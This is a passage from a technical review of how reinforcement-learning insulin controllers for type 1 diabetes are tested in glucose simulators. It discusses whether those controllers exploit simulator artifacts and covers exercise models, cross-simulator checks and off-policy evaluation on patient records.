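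Recent studies vary in how strictly they schedule meals. *GUIDE* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to recommend actions to people with type 1 diabetes, draws the hour of each main meal from a daily window.

| Study | Meals | Variation in timing | Variation in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* | 4 a day | None | None |
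| *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* | 4 a day | Up to 30 minutes either way | Up to 20 g either way |
| Fox and colleagues | 3 main meals and 3 snacks, all optional | Standard deviation of 30 to 60 minutes, within windows | Standard deviation of 15% |
| *GUIDE* | 3 main meals | Random hour from a window, such as 7:00–9:00 for breakfast | Random, within limits |
| *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* | Main meals and snacks | Even draw between set limits | Even draw between set limits |

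The neural-forecasting study in the first row, from November 2025, made it easiest for a controller to rely on fixed mealtimes. Its virtual adults ate 50 grams of carbohydrate at 8:00, 70 at 12:30, 15 at 16:00 and 60 at 19:00 every day for 44 days, the first 30 for training and the last 14 for testing. The controller's inputs included the time of day, and a fixed rule added insulin for scheduled or predicted meals, so some of the controller's anticipation of meals was designed rather than learned.

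With that controller, glucose was in range an average of 83.75 percent of the time and below 70 mg/dL 8.83 percent of the time, compared with 77.58 and 21.76 percent with PID. The PID baseline looks weak, because PID controllers tuned to each patient in Fox and colleagues' tests spent a median of only 2 percent of the time below 70, though with different meals.

Skipping lunch on a few of the 14 test days would have been a simple test of whether the controller depended on the timetable. The controller can give at most 3 units in a single dose, which would lower glucose by about 120 mg/dL in the average virtual adult if there were no food to offset it. A safety filter rejects or shrinks doses that its forecast shows to be dangerous, so it might catch a dose given for a skipped lunch. But the forecast also uses the time of day, and it comes from a network trained only on days with lunch at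 12:30.

*Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts 27 settings of a rule-based controller at every step, and reports that this approach is more robust to changes in meal size and timing. Such results are relevant to simulator exploitation only if the test meals fall outside the range the agent trained on.

### Wrong boluses and a shifting baseline

The four-meal study also shows how an error in the meal bolus can change a comparison. A conventional calculation sets the meal bolus in this study, and the learned policy controls the rest of the insulin. The patient can miscount carbohydrate by up to 30 percent in either direction. The researchers trained policies with nine rewards, first with one unit of insulin for every 30 grams of carbohydrate and then with one for every 25, which makes each bolus 20 percent larger.

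With the smaller boluses, the patient spent 2.42 percent of the time below 72 mg/dL under basal-bolus dosing. Five of the nine learned policies did worse, at 3.75 to 6.68 percent. With the larger boluses, the basal-bolus figure rose to 14.65 percent, and all nine learned policies looked safer than that baseline, at 0.08 to 4.86 percent.

The learned policies did correct for oversized boluses by reducing the background insulin afterward, which basal-bolus dosing could not do. But their ranking changed mostly because the baseline got worse. Someone who saw only the second comparison could conclude that all nine rewards lead to safe dosing, although five of them produced more hypoglycemia than the baseline when the boluses were smaller.

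### Learning from records instead of trial and error

In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without letting it try its own doses. Their algorithm favors doses with a high estimated reward but penalizes the policy for straying from the recorded ones. This should limit simulator exploitation, because a policy that stays close to the recorded doses has fewer chances to find unusual ones that happen to earn a high reward. However, the records also came from simglucose, where a PID controller and a standard bolus calculator had treated three virtual patients.

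The researchers then tried to teach the policy about regular mealtimes. They labelled part of the data as a patient might, giving higher reward to larger doses in the two hours before the usual mealtime. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2 to 44.2 percent because the policy gave more insulin after meals, raising its peak background rate from 0.026 to 0.046 units a minute. It did not increase the dose before meals, even though the labels rewarded this.

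Emerson and colleagues suggest that the PID data contained too few examples of varied dosing before meals. A second explanation is that the policy's inputs omit the time of day, without which it can't easily follow an instruction about mealtimes. The inputs cover only four hours of glucose and insulin, the insulin and carbohydrate still active, body weight and the average background dose. The experiment therefore doesn't show that offline learning protects against dependence on a routine. A policy given the time of day and trained on data from patients who often dose before eating might readily learn a routine.

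### False sensor lows

The same study simulated the false lows that occur when pressure is applied to the sensor. A controller that responds to such a reading cuts insulin, and true glucose rises. The researchers rewarded larger doses whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. With this reward, the policy gave 0.032 units a minute after a false low instead of 0.024, and glucose variability over the next eight hours fell from 32.7 to 31.1 percent.

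The gain was small. The researchers suggest that the unguided policy may already have been compensating for the false lows, as their group had seen in an earlier offline-learning study. That would be useful learning rather than exploitation, because real sensors produce these errors too.

But the reward rule could be dangerous outside the simulator. Glucose can really fall by 15 mg/dL in five minutes, for instance when someone exercises soon after a bolus. A policy that has learned to treat fast falls as sensor errors would then keep delivering insulin when it should stop. The extra 0.008 units a minute is about half a unit an hour, enough to lower glucose by roughly 19 mg/dL in the average virtual adult. The printed rule also does not depend on the direction of the change, so it rewards extra insulin during the rebound too.

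Simglucose doesn't simulate exercise, so it probably produces fewer real rapid drops in glucose than patients experience, and ignoring those drops does less harm in the simulator. Adding exercise and false low sensor readings to the same test would show whether the policy can distinguish real drops from false ones.

### Noise and the size of the dose

A policy trained in a simulator with too little noise could also learn to dose too aggressively. *Data-Driven Robust Control Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports this with a comparison of a learned controller under four levels of uncertainty, from none to high noise in both the sensor and the patient's response. The controller dosed most aggressively after meals with no uncertainty and least aggressively at the highest level. Glucose after meals fell furthest with no uncertainty, but hypoglycemia did not occur at any level.

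The result shows that the dose depends on the simulated noise, but it doesn't show that the more aggressive dosing would do harm. To test that, a researcher would have to run the policy trained without noise in the noisy simulator. The finding also suggests that simglucose's old sensor model may be partly protective. If it overstates the random error of current devices, policies trained on it may dose somewhat more cautiously than necessary, at least with respect to errors that fade quickly.

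### Repeated seeds

Fox and colleagues also tested what happens when every training run repeats the same random seed, and with it the same meals and sensor errors. They used seven virtual patients whose glucose was hard to control. When training always used one seed, 2.05 percent of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure, compared with 0.15 percent when each training run had a new seed. One patient, adult#009, accounted for most of the difference.

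The experiment changes one artifact and finds a large effect on safety, so it is strong evidence that the policies depended on the training sequence. It demonstrates overfitting, because new runs of the same simulator were enough to reveal the failures.

The later neural-forecasting study still ran all its controllers with fixed seeds so that others could reproduce the results. The sensor errors may have differed between simulated days, but the scores could reflect one lucky or unlucky sequence of errors. Repeating the 44 days with several fixed seeds would show how much the results vary and keep them reproducible.

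### Unstable training and the risk of choosing well

A policy can also become dangerous without any artifact, because neural network training is unstable. Fox and colleagues' policies swung between good and bad from one round of training to the next. Selecting policies carefully on validation data cut the failure rate from 44.56 to 0.07 percent, and training three times and keeping the best result lowered it to zero in their tests.

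These failures appeared in the simulator's own results, which distinguishes them from exploitation of the simulator's flaws. Running the same simulation for longer reveals that a policy is unstable, but a policy that exploits the simulator will keep scoring well.

Fox and colleagues trained a policy on one virtual patient and then continued its training on another. Before the additional training, its median risk was 10.31 and none of its runs failed. By the end, its median risk had fallen to 6.83, but 0.22 percent of runs failed, down from a peak of about 0.5 percent early on. The researchers suggest that the policy may have become too aggressive as it adapted to the new patient. The simulator counted the dangerous cases as failures, so this result does not show that the policy exploited a flaw in the simulator. Exploitation might look similar, however, because it could also improve a policy's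 average results while making it more dangerous in rare cases.

Selecting among many trained networks guards against unstable training but can make exploitation more likely. The researchers trained for 300 rounds with three restarts, which gave them as many as 900 networks to choose from for each patient, and they chose by simulated risk. This removes networks that fail in the simulator, but it also tends to favor any whose low risk comes from an error in the virtual patient. Validating on a second simulator with different equations would reduce that danger, because a network would have to score well under both sets of errors.

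## Experiments that add exercise or change the virtual patient

New meals and new random seeds do not change how the virtual patient responds to insulin. A stricter test changes that response by adding a process such as exercise or by giving the controller a patient it has never treated. Few studies test learned controllers with exercise, partly because the UVA/Padova simulator does not model it. Researchers develop and evaluate most of these controllers in that simulator, according to *GUIDE*.

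### Three ways to simulate a run

Other simulators do include it. Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues built one in Oregon, which they described in 2019 in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. It treats exercise as a temporary rise in insulin sensitivity. Two of its sensitivity factors control how insulin moves glucose out of the blood and into tissue, and during exercise the simulator multiplies both by

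(1 + Γ*M* ÷ 35) × (1 + 2.4*M*)

*M* is the share of the body's muscle that is working. Γ is the extra glucose that working muscle takes up, in mg per minute, and it rises over about half an hour to a level that depends on intensity. The simulator also multiplies a third factor, which controls how strongly insulin reduces the liver's glucose output, by 1 + Γ*M* ÷ 155. During a 45-minute run at 60 percent of maximum oxygen use, with *M* at 0.5, the first two factors rise to about 4.3 times their normal values and the third to about 1.2 times. All three return to normal when the run ends, but the slowest insulin effect in the model takes a few hours to fade.

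*New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* (Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) represents the effects of exercise as separate processes. In the model, working muscle takes up more glucose without needing insulin, and the liver releases more glucose until its stores run low. Insulin sensitivity also rises with the length and intensity of the activity, then fades with a time constant of 600 minutes, so about 37 percent of the rise remains after ten hours. A run at 17:00 therefore still strengthens the effect of basal insulin at 3:00.

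*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses a third version. In its equations for type 1 diabetes, heart rate increases glucose uptake but does not change insulin sensitivity.

| Effect of exercise | Oregon simulator | Deichmann and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose uptake that needs no insulin | No separate effect | Rises | Rises |
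| Insulin sensitivity | Rises until exercise ends | Rises, then fades over up to 48 hours | No change |
| Liver's glucose output | Falls, because insulin suppresses it more | Rises, then drops if stores run low | No change |

The three models differ in the direction in which the liver's output changes. A policy could look safe after an evening run in the Oregon simulator but cause overnight lows in Deichmann and colleagues' model. *Modelling glucose dynamics during moderate exercise in individuals with type 1 diabetes* compares six candidate models on data from 17 adults, which also suggests that researchers have not settled on one. The response to exercise also varies widely between people and from day to day in the same person. *Modeling Physical Activity Impact on Glucose Dynamics* (2023) calls the lack of accurate models a key limit on developing treatments for daily life.

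The validation of the Oregon simulator was a weak test of its exercise equations. Resalat and colleagues ran the same controller on 20 people and on 20 virtual patients matched by weight and daily insulin. Time in range over 3.5 days was 74.3 percent in the people and 78.1 percent in the simulator, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the people exercised on only two of those days, for 45 minutes at a time. If they exercised once on each of those two days, exercise took up less than 2 percent of the study, and a large error in the exercise equations could have gone unnoticed.

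Deichmann and colleagues tested their exercise model more directly, against glucose data from six other studies, and it predicted the trends well. To match the average glucose curves for type 1 diabetes closely, they re-estimated a few exercise parameters for each study. They used only data from healthy people to fit the part of the model that describes the liver's stores, had no independent data for high-intensity exercise, and left out anaerobic exercise such as strength training.

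### Learned controllers and unannounced exercise

*Reducing Exercise-Related Hypoglycemia in Automated Insulin Delivery with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is the closest test of a learned controller under exercise. It combines model predictive control with a learned component that adjusts basal insulin for exercise and was trained on a variety of exercise scenarios. One general policy improved glucose control, and a few extra training episodes for each individual improved it further.

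So reinforcement-learning policies can learn to handle exercise if their training includes it. This doesn't show how a policy trained only on patients at rest would respond to exercise, and most simglucose policies are trained that way.

Testing a controller with random exercise is not difficult. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) tested one that doesn't use reinforcement learning. In 50 simulated runs, moderate activity began at a random time between 40 and 80 minutes and lasted 24 to 36 minutes, followed by light activity. The controller cut insulin below the basal rate and kept glucose in a healthy range throughout. But this controller, too, was tested on a kind of disturbance it was designed to handle.

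To find out whether policies exploit the absence of exercise, researchers would need to train one policy on virtual patients who never exercise and another on patients who exercise at random times. They would then test both policies with and without exercise and compare them with a PID controller with fixed settings. Neither policy would receive a warning of exercise or a heart-rate signal.

Comparing the policy trained without exercise to PID gives the artifact-removal test. Comparing it to the policy trained with exercise adds a way to distinguish simulator exploitation from a lack of training on exercise. The policy trained with exercise can't predict when exercise will happen, so it has to dose a little more cautiously every day and should score slightly worse on patients who never exercise. If the policy trained without exercise does better on those patients but worse once patients exercise,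 its larger doses help only because exercise is missing, which is simulator exploitation. If it does worse under exercise and no better without it, it only lacked training on exercise.

Design details could easily spoil the result. If exercise always came at the same hour, a policy could learn when to expect it. Each policy would need several training runs, because training is unstable. The Oregon simulator gives virtual patients a snack ten minutes after glucose drops below 70 mg/dL, so researchers would have to count snacks as well as time below range. They could copy the exercise protocol from *Closed-loop glucose control in young people with type 1 diabetes*, a trial in which 20 young people did unannounced moderate exercise with and without sprints, and compare the simulated glucose with real traces.

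No published study appears to have run this experiment.

### One training patient and nine strangers

Changing the virtual patient is easier than adding exercise. In a large recent experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which tracks a penalty separately from the reward and requires the policy to keep the average total penalty under a limit. They trained each policy on one virtual patient in one-day runs, then tested it on nine others from the same group in seven-day runs. The groups covered children, adolescents and adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.

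The researchers wanted time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5. Like the Magni risk, this index penalizes low glucose more than high glucose.

| Algorithms | In range, training patient (%) | In range, unseen patients (%) | Risk, training patient | Risk, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven that met both limits in training | 82.8–89.4 | 74.1–77.7 | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |
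| PCPO, which never met them | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On unseen patients, all seven successful algorithms broke both limits on average and lost 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points of time in range. Meeting a constraint in training therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it for a patient with different insulin sensitivity or absorption.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret because this comparison doesn't include a fixed controller such as PID. Some of the nine unseen patients may be harder to treat, and PID might have done worse on them too. PCPO did slightly better on the unseen patients, but it controlled glucose so badly that this is only weak evidence that they were not harder overall. Training a new policy on each of the nine would show what time in range was achievable.

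Training on one patient is also an extreme case, which Kwon and colleagues chose in order to imitate the scarcity of patient data. The policies depended on the dynamics set by that patient's parameters, but a real person could have those parameters, so the result does not show that the policies exploited a flaw in the simulator.

The simulator contains artifacts that a policy could use. The policy's inputs include the carbohydrate still in the gut, which the program reads from the virtual patient's hidden state, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The policy also recommends food as well as boluses, and the virtual patient always complies unless a safety rule blocks the meal, so a policy could give too much insulin and then recommend a snack to correct it. Kwon and colleagues saw something like this when they added fixed safety rules to the policies. Large corrections caused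 lows, the lows triggered meals, and glucose swung up and down. But the training patient and the unseen patients share these features, so the measured loss can't show whether any policy relied on them.

### A filter that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that checks doses while the policy runs and requires no retraining. The filter forecasts glucose for up to two hours after each of the policy's most likely actions. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or goes too high, the filter makes that action less likely. When glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80 it does not intervene, because small errors in that range had caused repeated overcorrections.

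The paper's summary reports that two strong algorithms increased time in range by "13-14%". These are percentage points, and they come from patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In type 1 diabetes, the same two algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points. Six of the eight algorithms gained between 3.1 and 8.1 points, and the other two barely changed.

The filter adapts to each patient by fitting a weighted mix of learned glucose responses to that patient's recent data, which suits a test in which only the patient's parameters change. Its forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 mg/dL, but the forecasting network was trained on the same simulator that produced the test patients. The forecasts therefore omit any process that the simulator omits. If that process is exercise, the filter would approve a dose that is dangerous before a walk. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals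 or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Their equations include exercise, but their main experiments do not vary it, so they could use the same program for the exercise experiment.

### What randomized training can cover

Domain randomization tackles the problem during training instead. The program draws new parameters *ξ* for each episode, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best average return:

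maximize over π: average over *ξ* of *J*(π; *P*_ξ, *R*)

For insulin, *ξ* could include the sensitivity parameters *V*ₓ and *k*₃, the speed of absorption and the patient's weight. A policy trained this way tends to dose more cautiously.

A simplified calculation shows how much caution this adds. If a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL, the best correction is about 2.0 units, because the Magni risk is lowest near 139 mg/dL. If the fall per unit varies by a third either way, with 27, 40 and 53 mg/dL equally likely, the dose with the lowest average risk drops to about 1.8 units. That leaves the typical patient at 148 mg/dL instead of 140. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* estimated how much a raised heart rate lowers its triathlete's glucose. By that estimate, half an hour with his heart beating 60 times a minute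 faster than at rest would lower his glucose by 54 mg/dL, nearly seven times the extra margin of 8 mg/dL.

Varying the patient parameters more widely would add a safety margin but raise glucose on ordinary days. It still would not teach the controller the right response, because if each patient's parameters stay fixed during an episode, the controller never trains on a patient whose insulin needs change at 15:00 and change back overnight. Changing *V*ₓ or *k*₃ also cannot represent insulin leaking out of a loose infusion set, because those parameters act only on insulin that has reached the body.

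Researchers could change the parameters abruptly during the day, remove glucose at random or discard some of the insulin. These changes would imitate exercise and pump faults without a detailed model of either. But researchers would have to think of the missing process before adding it to the simulator, so the protection would come more from the new equation than from the randomness.

### DiabetSim

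DiabetSim, which Chengxi Li and colleagues released in November 2026 and describe in *DiabAgent*, is the most thorough attempt to simulate the missing processes. It uses Deichmann and colleagues' equations, including those for exercise, and adds illness, the dawn phenomenon and daily changes in insulin sensitivity. The simulated sensors have warm-up periods, gaps and falsely low readings caused by pressure on the sensor, and the simulated pumps can become blocked.

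Li and colleagues built 212 test tasks on it, most of them hard because of factors that simglucose doesn't model. By default, the controller isn't told about meals, exercise or illness. They tested five language models as controllers against basal-bolus dosing and OpenAPS, an open-source closed-loop system that follows fixed rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5 out of 100 on a measure combining time in range, hypoglycemia and variability. OpenAPS scored 71.2, and the other four models scored lower than that.

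In one task, a 39-year-old woman skips breakfast and lunch and exercises for long periods without reporting it. Claude inferred possible exercise, cut basal insulin and gave fast-acting carbohydrate. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6 percent of the time under Claude and 6.1 percent under OpenAPS. In another task, an adolescent's infusion set leaks repeatedly. Claude replaced the set once but did not detect the leak when it came back, and kept ordering more insulin. Her glucose was between 72 and 144 mg/dL for 11 percent of the time under Claude and 45 percent under OpenAPS.

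These controllers did not learn their dosing in DiabetSim. The language models' weights stayed fixed, and Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work. Their results show that unreported exercise and pump faults can separate good controllers from bad ones, but they provide no evidence that a trained policy exploits a simulator. Training a policy in simglucose and testing it in DiabetSim alongside OpenAPS would come much closer to providing that evidence.

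Li and colleagues also say that the gap between DiabetSim and real physiology limits what their results mean for patients. DiabetSim inherits the weaknesses of its exercise model, such as the lack of strength training. A policy trained in DiabetSim would have fewer omissions to exploit, but the added equations could themselves be wrong.

### When a second simulator helps

Testing a policy on a second simulator is useful to the extent that the two simulators make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 equally good policies, the one with the best simulated score appeared to keep glucose in range 77.5 percent of the time when the truth was 70. Suppose a second simulator has errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ to the errors of the first. The winner's expected score there is

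70 + ρ × 7.5

If the two simulators' errors are uncorrelated, the second simulator gives the true 70 percent on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it gives 76 percent, and the policy seems to have passed an independent test.

The metamodel study tested one controller, which did not use reinforcement learning, on two simulators that include exercise. Over 48 hours, the virtual patients ate several meals and did an hour of medium-intensity exercise. Time in range was 81.8 percent on the researchers' own simulator and 75.5 percent on the Oregon one. Time below range was 1.4 and 1.3 percent, respectively. A controller that suits its designers' model would be expected to have a lower time in range on another simulator, but the patients also differed. The researchers had also fitted their model to the Oregon patients in the same scenario before the test, which probably made the drop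 smaller.

Resalat and colleagues compared the Oregon simulator and a free version of the UVA/Padova simulator with records from ten people on a day without exercise. Their data show that simulators can err in opposite directions.

| | Below 70 mg/dL (%) | In range (%) | Above 180 mg/dL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.8 | 74.5 | 24.7 |
| Oregon simulator | 2.0 | 82.6 | 15.4 |
| UVA/Padova simulator | 0.0 | 69.6 | 30.4 |

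With only ten people, the differences from real patients were statistically significant just for time below 70 mg/dL, the measure that matters most for an aggressive policy. The UVA/Padova patients had no lows, so a policy that gives slightly too much insulin might be penalized in the Oregon simulator but not in UVA/Padova.

Researchers can also test a policy on two versions of the same simulator. The 2008 UVA/Padova version underestimated hypoglycemia, whereas the 2013 version significantly overestimated it in a comparison with patient data that Resalat and colleagues cite. Running the policy on both would give a rough lower and upper estimate of its time below range. Neither version includes exercise, however, so neither test would detect a policy that gives too much insulin before an afternoon walk.

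## Checks against recorded patient data

Records from real patients contain the effects of exercise, illness, snacks and faulty sensors, even when nobody noted the cause. But they show only what happened after the doses people received. If a policy exploits a simulator with doses that patients rarely take, a check against records has to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. The assumptions behind that estimate determine which simulator flaws the check can detect.

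### Virtual patients against hospital traces

The most direct check is to give virtual patients the same food and insulin as a real person and compare the glucose curves. Visentin did this for the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator with data from 24 adults in Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Each adult spent two 22-hour sessions in hospital, one on their usual pump settings and one with an algorithm controlling part of their insulin. They ate a dinner with about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with about 53. Staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, or every 15 minutes around an episode of low glucose. The sessions produced 96 post-meal traces.

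For each trace, Visentin ran all 100 virtual adults and kept the one whose glucose matched it best. He then applied an error grid, a method for judging glucose sensors on both the glucose value and its rate of change. The table gives the share of simulated values that were accurate or had only harmless errors.

| Measured glucose (mg/dL) | 2008 version (%) | 2013 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 40.7 | 86.4 |
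| 70 to 180 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Above 180 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

Above 70 mg/dL, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator are almost indistinguishable. Below 70, the 2008 version was wrong more than half the time. The real patients had 37 episodes of hypoglycemia, compared with 32 in their simulated matches from the 2013 version and 19 in those from the 2008 version. The patients spent 4.0 percent of the time below 70, compared with 6.2 percent for the 2013 matches and 2.5 percent for the 2008 matches, and both differences were statistically significant.

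This check caught an artifact that simglucose shares. It also showed a limitation of the constant parameters in both versions, because no single virtual adult could match the same person's glucose responses to both dinner and breakfast.

The matching was a lenient test, however. Choosing the closest of 100 simulated curves to a known trace shows that the simulator contains a virtual patient who could have produced that trace, but not that it can predict how the real patient would respond to a different dose. The matched virtual patients' carbohydrate ratios differed from the real ones by 67 percent on average. When Visentin considered only virtual adults with similar ratios, he found a match for all but eight traces, all of which contained hypoglycemia. He attributed these failures to ratios that gave the real patients too much insulin, but an overly aggressive policy would also give patients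 too much insulin.

Visentin's later fit to 47 people shows how a check can miss exercise even when the patients exercised. Each 23-hour session included 30 minutes of moderate activity at 15:00. The model doesn't represent exercise, so he left out that part of the data and fitted the remaining 20 hours. The fitted curves explained 96 percent of the variation in glucose on average. That figure measures how well the equations can describe a known glucose trace when their parameters are chosen to fit it, and it doesn't cover the hours he removed.

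Visentin used the 20-person study of identical meals to model the daily changes in insulin sensitivity that were later added to the 2017 version. When he repeated the study in the simulator, glucose was higher after breakfast than after the other meals, as it had been in the real patients. But the model was built with data from those same 20 people, so the agreement is weak evidence that it fits anyone else. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues report that the finished version reproduces the variation within a day and the overnight rise in glucose seen in clinical data. These comparisons can show whether the simulator lacks a daily rhythm, but they don't test how it models exercise or illness.

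### Why agreement at usual doses is not enough

A simulator can match every recorded trace and still be wrong about an unusual dose. Suppose a person whose glucose is 150 mg/dL eats the same meal each day and always takes between 3.5 and 4.5 units of insulin for it. In model A, the meal raises glucose by 160 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 40. In model B, the meal raises glucose by 120 and each unit lowers it by 30.

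| Dose (units) | Final glucose, model A (mg/dL) | Final glucose, model B (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 170 | 165 |
| 4.0 | 150 | 150 |
| 4.5 | 130 | 135 |
| 6.5 | 50 | 75 |

Over the doses this person takes, the models never differ by more than 5 mg/dL, which sensor error would easily hide. But at 6.5 units, model A predicts dangerous hypoglycemia and model B predicts glucose in range. If model A is right, a policy trained on model B could give 6.5 units in training and never encounter the low that this dose would cause in the person.

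The same limit applies when researchers test one controller on both real and virtual patients, as Resalat and colleagues did with 20 of each. If time in range is similar in the two groups, that supports the simulator for the doses that controller tends to give, but a learned policy may give very different doses.

### Weighting the recorded days

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how much reward a new policy would have collected, using only records made under an old one. Importance weighting does this by counting some recorded days more than others. A day counts for more if the new policy would have been likelier than the old one to give the doses in the record:

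weight of a day = product over all steps of π(dose | history) ÷ *b*(dose | history)

estimated return = average over recorded days of (weight × reward on that day)

Here π is the new policy and *b* is the policy that produced the records. Each term is the probability that its policy gives the recorded dose. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give that dose, the step doubles the day's weight.

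The method does not need equations that model the body, so with real patient records it could detect a loss caused by exercise, illness or a blocked infusion set. The records would have to include such days, and the new policy's doses would have to resemble the recorded ones.

That last condition is very hard to meet over a whole day. A controller that works in five-minute steps makes 288 decisions a day. If the new policy is only slightly less likely to give each recorded dose, with a ratio of 0.9 at every step, the day's weight is

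0.9²⁸⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁴

A day with a ratio of 1.1 at every step would have a weight of about 8 × 10¹¹. The weights average 1 in theory, but in practice nearly all of them are close to zero and one or two days determine the estimate.

This can waste most of the recorded data. Suppose the recorded doses at each step follow a bell curve, and the new policy's average dose is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. A hundred recorded days then carry about as much information as six days recorded under the new policy. If the shift is two-tenths, about 100,000 recorded days carry as much information as one. Evaluating four hours at a time helps, since 0.9⁴⁸ is about 0.006, but it leaves out the later effects of insulin.

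Many controllers also calculate exactly one dose from each history, so their records don't show what any other dose would have done in the same situation, and weighting can't add that information. If a policy exploits a simulator through rare doses, the method may have no usable data for evaluating it. Researchers would notice this if they inspected the weights.

A less visible failure occurs when people choose doses for unrecorded reasons. Suppose a patient halves the lunch bolus before every afternoon run but never logs the runs. The full boluses in the record all come from days without exercise, so they look safe. An evaluation of a policy that always gives the full bolus would rely on those days, even though the policy would also give it before runs. The real data would then have the same flaw as the simulator, because neither includes a full lunch dose followed by exercise.

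### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long product of ratios by training a network to estimate the value of each dose. For every recorded step, it adjusts the network *Q* so that

*Q*(situation, recorded dose) ≈ reward + γ × *Q*(next situation, new policy's dose)

At first the estimates on the right are arbitrary. After each round of fitting, the algorithm recalculates them and fits again, so the estimates for earlier doses gradually include rewards from later steps. The new policy's estimated return is the average of the final estimates for the doses it would choose at the start of each recorded day.

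The last term of the equation is the weak point because it uses the value of the new policy's dose. The patient may never have received that dose in that situation, so the network has to extrapolate. If it overestimates the value of a large correction, the error spreads back to all the situations that lead to that correction. A policy trained with similar estimates is also likely to favour the overvalued doses.

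### When the evaluation shares the artifact

Frost and colleagues tested fitted Q-evaluation by comparing its predictions with the returns that the agents achieved. They were studying an artifact of data preparation that arises because hospital staff measure glucose and change insulin at irregular times, but researchers often average the records into fixed intervals, or bins, before training. The team reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data resampled this way.

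Grouping patient records into time bins can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 14:05 and raises the insulin at 14:19. With two-hour bins, both events fall in the 14:00–16:00 bin. The recommended procedure pairs each bin's insulin with the previous bin's glucose, so that the insulin's effects aren't mistaken for the reason for giving it. As a result, the high reading at 14:05 appears to come after the increase in insulin.

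Frost and colleagues looked for this in the intensive-care records of 12,238 patients on insulin infusions at a Boston hospital. Staff typically raised insulin 14 minutes after a high reading and reduced it 8 minutes after a low one. Binning reversed the apparent order of the reading and the insulin change in more than 70 percent of these pairs. It also hid low and high readings that averaged out within a bin.

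To measure the effect on learned policies, the team modified simglucose so that each decision about the insulin rate lasted a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A moderately skilled learned agent acted as the clinician and generated 10 million steps of data. The team then trained three offline algorithms on the original data, on data split into 10-minute decisions, and on data grouped into two- or four-hour bins. One algorithm copied the recorded doses, and the other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, searched for better doses while staying close to the recorded ones. The team trained each combination of algorithm and dataset 50 times and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

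Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original data. When the data were grouped into four-hour bins, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than agents trained on the original data.

Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate for the Q-learning agents trained on the original data or the 10-minute version. On the binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The agents had learned doses that looked good only because the records were distorted, and the evaluation estimated the value of those doses from records with the same distortion.

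This is strong evidence that the agents depended on an artifact and that a standard check missed it, although the artifact came from the data processing and the harm was to virtual patients. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates, whereas the experiment used random decision times. Closed-loop records are already evenly spaced in time, so binning is less of a problem for them unless researchers average the data further.

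The experiment also shows that evaluation on simulated records can't reveal what the simulator leaves out. Where fitted Q-evaluation was accurate, it predicted a score in simglucose. If simglucose lacks exercise, so do the records it generates, and even an accurate evaluation reproduces the simulator's mistake.

### Replaying a recorded day

Replay simulation keeps a real person's day and changes only the insulin. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, by Screven and colleagues, uses a simple form of it. For each interval in the record, the method calculates the part of the glucose change that insulin does not explain:

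added glucose = change in glucose + active insulin × insulin sensitivity

Active insulin here means the units that take effect during the interval. Sensitivity is the fall in glucose per unit, taken from the user's settings. Added glucose accounts for everything else that affects the readings, including meals, exercise, stress and sensor noise. To test another controller, the method keeps the added glucose and subtracts the effect of the new doses.

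Suppose glucose rises from 150 to 210 mg/dL over three hours while 1 unit of insulin acts, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The added glucose is then 60 + 40 = 100 mg/dL. If a new controller gives 2 more units, which also act within those three hours, glucose changes by 100 − 3 × 40 = −20 mg/dL and ends at 130. This estimate is sensible if the added glucose came from lunch, which the person would have eaten anyway.

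It is not sensible if the person ate to treat low glucose. For example, another record might start at 150 mg/dL. In the first 90 minutes, 2.5 units of insulin act and glucose falls to 65 mg/dL. The person then eats 30 grams of carbohydrate, which adds about 75 mg/dL. Another unit acts over the next 90 minutes, and glucose ends at 100 mg/dL. The added glucose is 15 mg/dL in the first half and 75 mg/dL in the second.

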